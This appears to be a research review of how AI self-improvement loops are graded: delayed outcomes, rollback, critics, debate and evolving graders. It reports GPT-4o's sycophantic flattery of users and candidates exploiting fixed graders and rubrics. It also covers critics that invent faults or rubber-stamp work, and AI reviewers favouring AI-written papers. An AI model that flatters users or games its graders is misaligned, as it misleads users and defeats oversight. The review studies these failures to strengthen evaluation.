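Ties count as mistakes here, so the 34 per cent does not mean the judge preferred the faulty answer in the other 66 per cent of cases. The figures for real chats are also shaky, because the judge and human annotators agreed only weakly on what had been fixed (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

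Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges revisions poorly when it cannot fix the error itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions, again using only cases with one right choice. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 per cent of the time when it had fixed the same error by itself, but 72.2 per cent when it had needed the feedback. A grader like this would be less reliable on the errors that the loop needs outside help to correct.

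The 15.5-point gap does not come entirely from shared blind spots, since an error that is hard to fix may also be hard for any judge to see. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also speculate that feedback contains information missing from the model's weights. In their direct comparisons, however, the judge chose the original over the damaged answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time, which counts against this explanation for the planted errors. The judge could evidently detect the errors when little else differed, but seems to have missed them when the revisions also differed in style and structure.

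On Qwen's planted-error cases, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for Qwen itself. But on Gemini 3 Flash's cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3 Flash. Outside corrections may therefore become more valuable as a candidate catches up with its grader.

Real users are less helpful than the simulated ones, who knew exactly which error to report. Only 47.9 per cent of the real complaints concerned something that should change for everybody. The rest included personal preferences, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. A loop that trained on every complaint could apply one user's preferences to everyone.

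### Thirty rounds before the first verdict

Suppose a loop accepts one change a day, and the outcome of each change takes 30 days to arrive. When the first outcome arrives, the loop has already accepted 30 changes, 29 of them on top of the first. If one accepted change in 20 does harm, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 is harmful. Running the loop ten times faster makes the problem worse, because an outcome such as a customer discovering a bad contract still takes 30 days to arrive, and the loop accepts 300 changes in that time.

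The developer could wait for each outcome before starting the next round, but the loop would then complete about 12 rounds a year instead of 365. A faster option is to let the loop continue in private and release its changes as a monthly bundle. But if the bundle does badly, the developer cannot tell from the outcome which of the 30 changes was at fault. Repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes would find a single harmful change in five tests, which would take five months at 30 days each. Testing all 30 changes separately at the same time would take only a month but would need 30 groups of users. Neither method is reliable if the harm comes from a combination of changes.

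Staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. This limits the number of people harmed, but a failure that takes 30 days to appear takes just as long in a small group, which also provides less evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. If users report only one failure in a hundred, the developer needs about 3 million uses without a report.

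Rollback restores an earlier version after a bad verdict. It is quick if the developer has kept that version, but it discards every later improvement and cannot undo harm already done. In a loop that edits prompts or code, the developer may be able to remove only the faulty change if no later change depends on it. A training loop mixes its changes in the model's weights, so the developer usually has to return to an older version and train again.

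The developer can also use outcomes to recalibrate the grader rather than to score each change. Suppose each of the 30 changes produces ten outcomes, and 80 per cent of all outcomes are good. For a single change, the standard error of the success rate is about 13 points, too large to tell most good changes from bad ones. For all 300 outcomes together, it is just over 2 points. If the grader had predicted 95 per cent success, the developer can tell that it was too optimistic and raise the pass mark for the next day's round. Recalibration can therefore improve decisions made before their own outcomes arrive, but the developer still needs staged release and rollback to limit the harm from changes that pass.

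The correction is always somewhat out of date. Zhou's judge became much easier to fool after only two rounds of self-play, and in this example the newest outcomes concern a system from 30 rounds earlier. The loop also gets outcomes only for the changes it releases. If the gate accepts 40 of 100 proposals and 30 of those 40 turn out well, the developer learns that a quarter of the accepted changes failed, but not how many of the 60 rejected proposals would have turned out well. To find out, the developer would have to try a random few of them where failure would do little harm.

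Public reactions to a released model have a different selection problem, because the people who post about it may not be typical of its users. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi) reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high benchmark scores, and describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reduces this selection problem by testing six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

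### Papers graded by people who had studied the same question

A replication or later work may take years to show whether a piece of research was any good, so an expert's verdict is often the best available substitute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, but not the paper itself, and writes its own. The original authors then grade the agent's paper like a conference submission. They have usually spent months on the question, and the agent cannot look up their answer.

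The study used two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one about controlling the personas of language models and one about detecting when data in tables has changed from what a model expects. For each, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model use and extra computing power. The authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found little new in the results.

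Each agent could also send its drafts to a reviewer, a separate instance of the model that saw only the finished PDF. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it usually returned a "weak reject", one or two grades above the human verdicts. It noticed many of the faults that the humans did. For example, one human author objected that the main personality traits appeared hand-picked, and the AI reviewer called them "the friendliest possible case". The reviewer mixed these serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

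So the AI reviewer mostly found the faults but underrated how serious they were. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a better-calibrated reviewer might have made the agents change their approach. This is plausible, but neither agent started again even after repeated rejections, so harsher grades alone might not have been enough. Two papers are also too few to calculate a correction to the reviewer's grades. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, so the results do not show whether this one could recognise a good paper.

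The human verdicts may be biased too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Blind conference review would avoid some of this bias but is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, but both models now have successors that may do better.

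### Experts' choices between safety proposals

A research loop must also choose which proposals to pursue, usually long before anyone can know the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make the same choices as experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Four of ten recruited researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

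Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and nearly all the others did no better than guessing. The models came from eight companies, so switching to another company's judge would not have matched the researchers' judgement either. But the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, and even Fable did only slightly better than chance.

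Fable was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models still did. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Showing models examples of the researchers' past choices helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, and some models used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

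The researchers' choices are uncertain. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and the 77 per cent applies to pairs selected for a clear and confident difference. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, and the schedule supports that estimate. The same comment said that Fable had no web search. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with an expert's early opinion rather than with the eventual outcome.

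Models may be better at designing a study than at choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested this in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A loop might therefore become very efficient at running experiments but still rely on people to decide which questions are worth studying.

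### Outcomes that have already happened

A developer can avoid some of the waiting by testing a grader on past events. *Proof of Time* gives models evidence from before a cutoff date, usually January 2025, and takes the answers from a later snapshot. This works only if the model did not see the answers in training. GPT-5.2's knowledge extended to the end of August 2025, so it needed a later cutoff, and future models will need more recent outcomes.

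Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, applied a similar method to research proposals. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in the same four fields in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but were much worse at matching its concrete approaches.

This comparison could penalise a good idea because nobody else had it. However, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated those with no human counterpart lowest, so most were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. Papers also show what researchers chose to work on, not whether it succeeded. *TastyBench* judges a project by how quickly its paper gathers citations, but its researchers suspect this proxy is flawed. A loop that optimised for citation speed could learn to pick fashionable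 subjects.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings came from outside the model, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

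OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Like the new reward, the A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it probably shared some of the reward's bias. Testing the model on more users in the same way could have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the problem.

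The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could roll back this quickly because it still had the old version and noticed the fault within days. Many people could still have been exposed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

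The case also shows how hard it can be to trace an outcome to its cause. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI could say only that each may have contributed to the harm. If the combination caused it, testing each change separately would not have found it.

Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Waiting longer would reveal some harms that an immediate rating misses, such as a user regretting an impulsive decision. But a loop can optimise a delayed outcome too. If it rewarded a model for users who were still active a month later, it might favour versions that made people emotionally dependent, because dependent users would also keep coming back. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy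 and committing to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good. The testers' unease was useful partly because the company had not trained the model to satisfy them.

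## Adversarial critics and graders trained inside the loop

Developers who can't wait weeks for an outside outcome can have another model look for faults before release. An adversarial critic is a model or person rewarded for finding faults in a candidate or in a grader's verdict. Unlike a second grader, which may call a candidate wrong without showing why, a critic has to produce a fault that something else can check. For example, a critic could point out that the earlier median program returns 1 for the list 3, 1, 2. Anyone can confirm this by running the program and comparing its output with that of a trusted reference solution, which returns 2.

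When a gate requires every grader's approval, each added grader's false alarms can block more sound changes. When a gate instead checks critics' objections, it discards the ones that fail, so critics can raise any number of false objections without blocking a sound change, as long as the check is reliable. A critic finding no fault is weaker evidence than an objection that passes the check, because the critic can miss faults. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty and the critic exposes 7 of them, 3 of the remaining 93 are still faulty.

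### What a critic should earn

Suppose a critic earns r for a confirmed fault, loses c for an objection that fails, and gets nothing for staying silent. If an objection succeeds with probability p, it pays to object when

p > c / (r + c).

If failed objections carry no penalty, the critic will object to everything, because even a tiny chance of success justifies an objection. If the penalty for a failed objection equals the reward for a successful one, the critic will object only when it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is four times the reward, it needs to be 80 per cent sure, and many real faults that are hard to demonstrate will go unreported.

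Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar trade-off in training. In their coding experiments, a small model read a Python function and either called it correct or gave a counterexample to show it was buggy. Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so the answer "correct" earned a reward b without any check, even on a faulty program. A counterexample earned r if it worked and nothing otherwise. On a faulty program, objecting has a higher expected reward than approving only if pr > b, where p is the probability that the counterexample works. If 70 per cent of the model's counterexamples work, r must be more than 1.43 times b.

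The threshold held up well across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run that started above it collapsed into approving nearly everything. Some runs that started slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the model's counterexamples improved during training and p rose. In a control, the reward for objecting had the same average at the start but was given at random, so better objections did not increase it. Every control run below the threshold collapsed. In one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the truth from a collapsed model's internal activity, so the reward had changed the model's reports more than its ability to tell what was true.

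Too large a reward for finding faults also does harm. When pr/b was 3, two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, even though objecting to a correct program was never rewarded. Learning to answer "buggy" on faulty programs probably also made that answer more likely on similar-looking correct ones. When pr/b was 2, the models recognised correct programs about as well as before training. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward and reducing it once the counterexamples have improved. On the harder logic task, models trained this way still objected to at least 67 per cent of the false claims, compared with at most 47 per cent for models trained on the lower reward throughout.

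### Invented faults

If no program can check an objection, a person or another model has to decide whether it is correct. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early code critic, relied on people. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it on code in which contractors had planted bugs and on the contractors' comparisons of different critiques. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. It also invented bugs, though people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone. A reward based on people's preferences can't fully prevent invented bugs, because a false objection may still be convincing.

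More recent critics rely more on execution. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a code critic using the results of running the code. On a sample of 250 problems, adding the critic reduced all seven types of bug. Wrong imports and library calls fell most, by 34 per cent. The critic was also most reliable at flagging the types that fell most. The method needs executable tests for every training problem, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing documentation unless someone first builds a checker. *SWE-Critix* (2026) also trains on test results, but it rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a coding agent has solved its task. The model is therefore a grader rather than a critic, and it could receive the same reward for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason.

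Poor instructions can also lead a critic to invent faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model from one company audited scientific code written by another company's model. When its instructions began with the whole research problem, the auditor flagged 68.7 per cent of the correct pieces of code, sometimes objecting that one step didn't solve the entire problem. Naming the single step to check reduced this to 36.0 per cent, but it also reduced the share of faulty pieces flagged from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent.

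Another safeguard is to let the candidate reply to its critic. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an agent writes programs that detect faults in code, a stronger model criticises their findings, and the agent can contest verdicts it considers wrong. Without the critic, the detectors found more real faults but also raised more false alarms. Letting the agent reply is only a partial safeguard, because an agent that can rebut a mistaken objection might also persuade the critic to drop a correct one.

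### Faults that the critic shares

A critic can't help with a fault it can't detect. For such a fault, p in the pay-off rule is zero, so no reward r can make pr exceed b, and raising r would only encourage the critic to invent faults. In the earlier example, a candidate got 20 of 100 answers wrong, and its grader shared 10 of those errors. A critic that also missed those 10 but exposed 70 per cent of the others would still leave 13 wrong answers.

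Dong measured how much repeated readings and a mixture of models improve the detection of faulty programs. The test set contained 110 Python programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading by GPT-5.6-terra flagged 10.7 per cent of them. Eight readings together flagged 30.0 per cent, but also 16.0 per cent of the correct programs. Six sets of models, with forty readings in all, missed 32 of the 110 faulty programs.

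In 25 of those 32, two model raters agreed that the written specification didn't settle what the hidden test expected. A careful reader could have missed these faults too, so they don't seem to be blind spots in the usual sense. One of the raters had also run the study, so someone else needs to check this classification. If it is right, the remedy is a better specification, just as giving a judge a missing source document helps more than adding a second judge.

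The check can miss errors too. Suppose the reference solution for the median also fails to sort its list. A critic that correctly objects to the program's answer for 3, 1, 2 will then get no reward, because the program and the reference both return 1. If this happens often, training will teach the critic to stop reporting that fault, and the critic will pick up an error that began in the candidate and the reference.

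Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* that leading models are more likely to miss errors in research-level mathematics than in Olympiad proofs.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, each acting as the other's critic and rewarded for winning. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. The judge would only have to settle the point on which the debaters finally disagreed, rather than solve the whole problem.

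Debate experiments in 2024 gave encouraging but uneven results. Khan and colleagues had judges choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could check part of each argument. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, the opposite of what happened to the judge in Zhou's self-play. However, Khan's group made the debaters more persuasive mainly by picking the most persuasive of several arguments, not by training the debaters over many rounds.

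Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped a weaker judge when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. This is a serious limitation in a self-improvement loop, where the grader can often read everything the candidate can.

A dishonest debater can also hide one false step among so many that its opponent lacks the computation to find it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate to counter this, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The result is theoretical, and the method does not supply knowledge that both debaters lack.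 If neither model knows that a command deletes documents, the one assigned to argue against the command has no evidence to offer, even though it has a reason to attack it.

### Scores from a changing grader

Critics find faults in the candidate's work, but the grader may also need to change. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a writing agent trained against a fixed reviewer until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its validation papers. After that, the reviewer could no longer tell better papers from worse ones. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue from cases like this that the evaluation should become harder as the agent improves (*who evaluates the evaluator*, 2026). *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent and its grader in turn, and reports better results on four benchmarks than with a fixed grader.

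Once the grader changes, however, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Suppose the original system scored 60 with the first grader and the final system scores 65 with the last one. By the last grader's standard, the improvement is 25 points if that grader would have given the original system 40, but zero if it would have given it 65. The developer can't tell which is the case from the two recorded scores, and has to score both systems with the same grader.

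Mixing scores from old and new graders causes a further problem in a search that keeps many candidates. Suppose candidate A passed 80 of 100 evaluations by a lenient grader, and candidate B passed 12 of 20 by its stricter replacement. A looks better, at 80 per cent to B's 60, but the new grader might pass only 40 per cent of A's work. A loop that pools the scores will keep favouring A just because A was tested early, when the grader was lenient.

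### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its grader

The Red Queen system allows its graders to change, but only at set points. It keeps an archive of agent programs, each containing one or more agents that do tasks, one or more that grade, and one that edits the code. The search works as follows:

1. The system freezes the current grader for a period called an epoch. During the epoch, it creates edited versions of promising programs and evaluates them, so that every score in the epoch follows the same standard.
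2. At the end of the epoch, the current grader and its challengers face a fixed set of examples, called the anchor, whose labels come from people or from executed tests. A challenger takes over only if it scores higher, and a tie leaves the current grader in place.
3. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old grader. It keeps the scores that didn't, such as results from running tests, and has the new grader rescore old work as needed.

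The comparison on the anchor uses a cautious estimate of each grader's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution, which makes it harder for a challenger to win by luck. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while a current grader that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73 and keeps its place. If every estimate is within 2 points of the grader's real score on the anchor, a replacement can lower that score by at most 4 points. This limit applies only to the anchor, and a grader can do better there while getting worse at grading the candidate's actual work.

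Deleting the old scores proved necessary. In a control run that kept them, the rankings of candidates before and after a grader replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new grader had hardly any influence. To limit rescoring, the system makes each epoch about twice as long as the one before. A search with 12,288 evaluations then needs at most about 24,600 repeat evaluations, whereas rescoring everything after each evaluation could take about 75 million.

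### Two more tasks out of twenty-eight

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the best coding agent that the system found passed 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for the agent found by a search with a fixed standard. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The held-out set contained only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks (23 against 21). On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the first agent passed 119 of 166 tasks (71.7 per cent) and the second passed 116 (69.9 per cent).

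Even if these gains are real, the evolving grader may not be the cause. The Red Queen search used a code reviewer as well as the benchmark's tests, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an evolving reviewer from the benefit of having any reviewer. The reviewers that guided the search to its best DeepSWE coder were also very poor. Each reviewer before the last accepted between 82 and 100 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer took over after the best coder had appeared. It accepted 20.8 per cent of failing patches but only 35.0 per cent of passing ones, for a Youden's index of about 0.14. Any benefit more likely came from code that the coder and the reviewer shared. Of the accepted code changes, 83 per cent affected this shared code, so work on one role could improve the other.

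### Reviewers that were kinder to AI-written papers

In the paper-writing experiments, the anchor was a set of human decisions to accept or reject research papers. The baseline reviewer, which evolved in a search whose grader was never replaced, accepted 45 per cent of a set of human papers and 64 to 86 per cent of those by three AI writers. This could be a form of self-preference, or the AI papers could have been better. The second explanation seems unlikely because the AI writers started from the titles and abstracts of human papers, but nobody independently measured the quality of the AI papers.

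To correct the difference, the system collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from its accuracy on papers people had accepted, a quarter from its accuracy on papers people had rejected, and a quarter from the share of the collected AI papers it rejected. A reviewer that rejected everything would score only 0.5, because it would be wrong about every paper people had accepted.

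The selected reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of papers by the system's own writers. But its accuracy on the human papers was 80 per cent, compared with 84 per cent before the correction and 88 per cent for the baseline reviewer. People had accepted half of those papers, so the reviewer treated the two groups equally partly by rejecting too many human papers. The method also assumes that every AI paper in the collection deserved rejection. If some were good, it trained the reviewer to reject good work.

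On average, four model reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the baseline's papers and 40.5 per cent of the best writing agent's. One of the four was the system's own reviewer, but the increase is similar without it, from 25.7 to 43.7 per cent. No human reviewer saw the papers. As Zhou's experiments showed, work that becomes more convincing to one model judge can also become more convincing to others, so agreement among the four doesn't establish that the papers got better.

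### Stopping before the grader goes wrong

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on rewards from a copy of itself. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric and explains why. The copy, updated after every training step, scores this reasoning from 0 to 4. The reward uses no human labels, but a set of 100 human-verified prompts determines when training stops.

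The format of the two roles' answers mattered a good deal. When judge and copy both answered yes or no, training made "yes" more likely in both roles. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73 per cent. When the copy gave a number instead, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy rose from 72 to 79 per cent.

To choose the stopping point, Liu and colleagues calculated

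V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on the human-verified prompts and e is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The copy's error counts double because training compares two scores at a time, and each can be wrong. If accuracy rises from 74 to 76 per cent while e grows from 0.26 to 0.35, V falls from 0.74 to 0.69. The judge looks better, but the reward that trains it has become less reliable.

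In the main run, with Qwen3.5-9B, V peaked at step 130 of 200.

| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hard criteria used for stopping | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on the full set of criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

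A developer who tracked only accuracy on the hard criteria would have stopped at step 180, when scores on just two of four outside benchmarks were still above their starting levels. So even human labels can mislead if they cover too narrow a part of the grader's job. With another model, Gemma, selecting by accuracy alone led to the same step as selecting by V, so the extra measurement doesn't always make a difference.

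### Ten labelled examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much less human guidance. Its grader combines small detectors, each of which checks an answer for one kind of flaw. A search adjusts the combination to agree with ten reference examples and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A labelled set that the search never uses serves as an audit. The grader and the agent's skills evolve together.

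On held-out tasks in programming, database queries and report writing, the skill loop with the evolved grader achieved 88 to 110 per cent of the improvement it achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. Without the safeguards based on the reference examples, the grader collapsed into a detector that measured nothing useful.

The reference examples didn't prevent every failure. In report writing, the evolved skills exploited the rubric until an independent judge exposed the problem and adding one detector fixed it. Excluding ties, another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 per cent of pairs. Ten examples are also too few to certify a grader. A grader that is right only 74 per cent of the time would still get all ten right about once in 20 attempts, so a search that tries many combinations will find some graders that pass by luck.

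### A fixed grader or an evolving one

A fixed grader is much easier to audit than one trained inside the loop, because its scores are comparable across rounds and its errors don't change while a developer studies them. But the candidate has the whole run to learn those errors, and the grader may stop distinguishing good work from better work. Replacing the grader can remove a known error but may introduce several unmeasured ones.

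Experiments suggest that the way a grader is updated matters more than whether it is updated at all. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) trained a small network to produce short sequences while a second network judged them. There were only 4,096 possible sequences, so Sarr could calculate the true average quality of the first network's output exactly. Average quality reached 1.59 when the judge was updated along with the candidate and 1.61 when the judge stayed fixed, so freezing the judge helped little. Updating the judge once for every ten updates to the candidate raised quality to 1.91, and adding occasional corrections with true labels raised it to 1.98. The experiment used no language models, so it gives a reason to test slower updates in real loops but doesn't show that they work there.

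In the Red Queen system's own comparison on mathematical proofs, the best proof-writing agent scored 3.60 out of 7 when the grader could change during the search and 3.05 when it stayed fixed, but the uncertainty ranges (2.55 to 4.67 and 2.11 to 4.04) overlap heavily. In Liu's experiments, accuracy on the hard criteria reached only 62.7 per cent when a frozen copy of the same size replaced the evolving one. A frozen checker three times as large did almost as well as the evolving copy on those criteria, better on two outside benchmarks and worse on HealthBench. A fixed grader may therefore be good enough if it starts out considerably stronger than the candidate, though that advantage shrinks as the candidate improves.

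An evolving grader still depends on a fixed anchor, and errors in that anchor will survive every replacement of the grader. If human reviewers accepted weak papers because they were well written, a new grader that does the same will score well against their decisions and replace the old one. The anchor also becomes less reliable with repeated use, like any other hidden test. In the DeepSWE run, the system replaced the reviewer 11 times using the same 114 validation examples, and each comparison was another chance for a reviewer to win by luck.

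A developer can renew the anchor by having people check a random sample of the work that the grader has recently accepted. Errors that the candidate has learned to exploit should appear there first. Human checks also avoid the Red Queen correction's assumption that all accepted AI papers are bad, because the checkers can label good papers as good.
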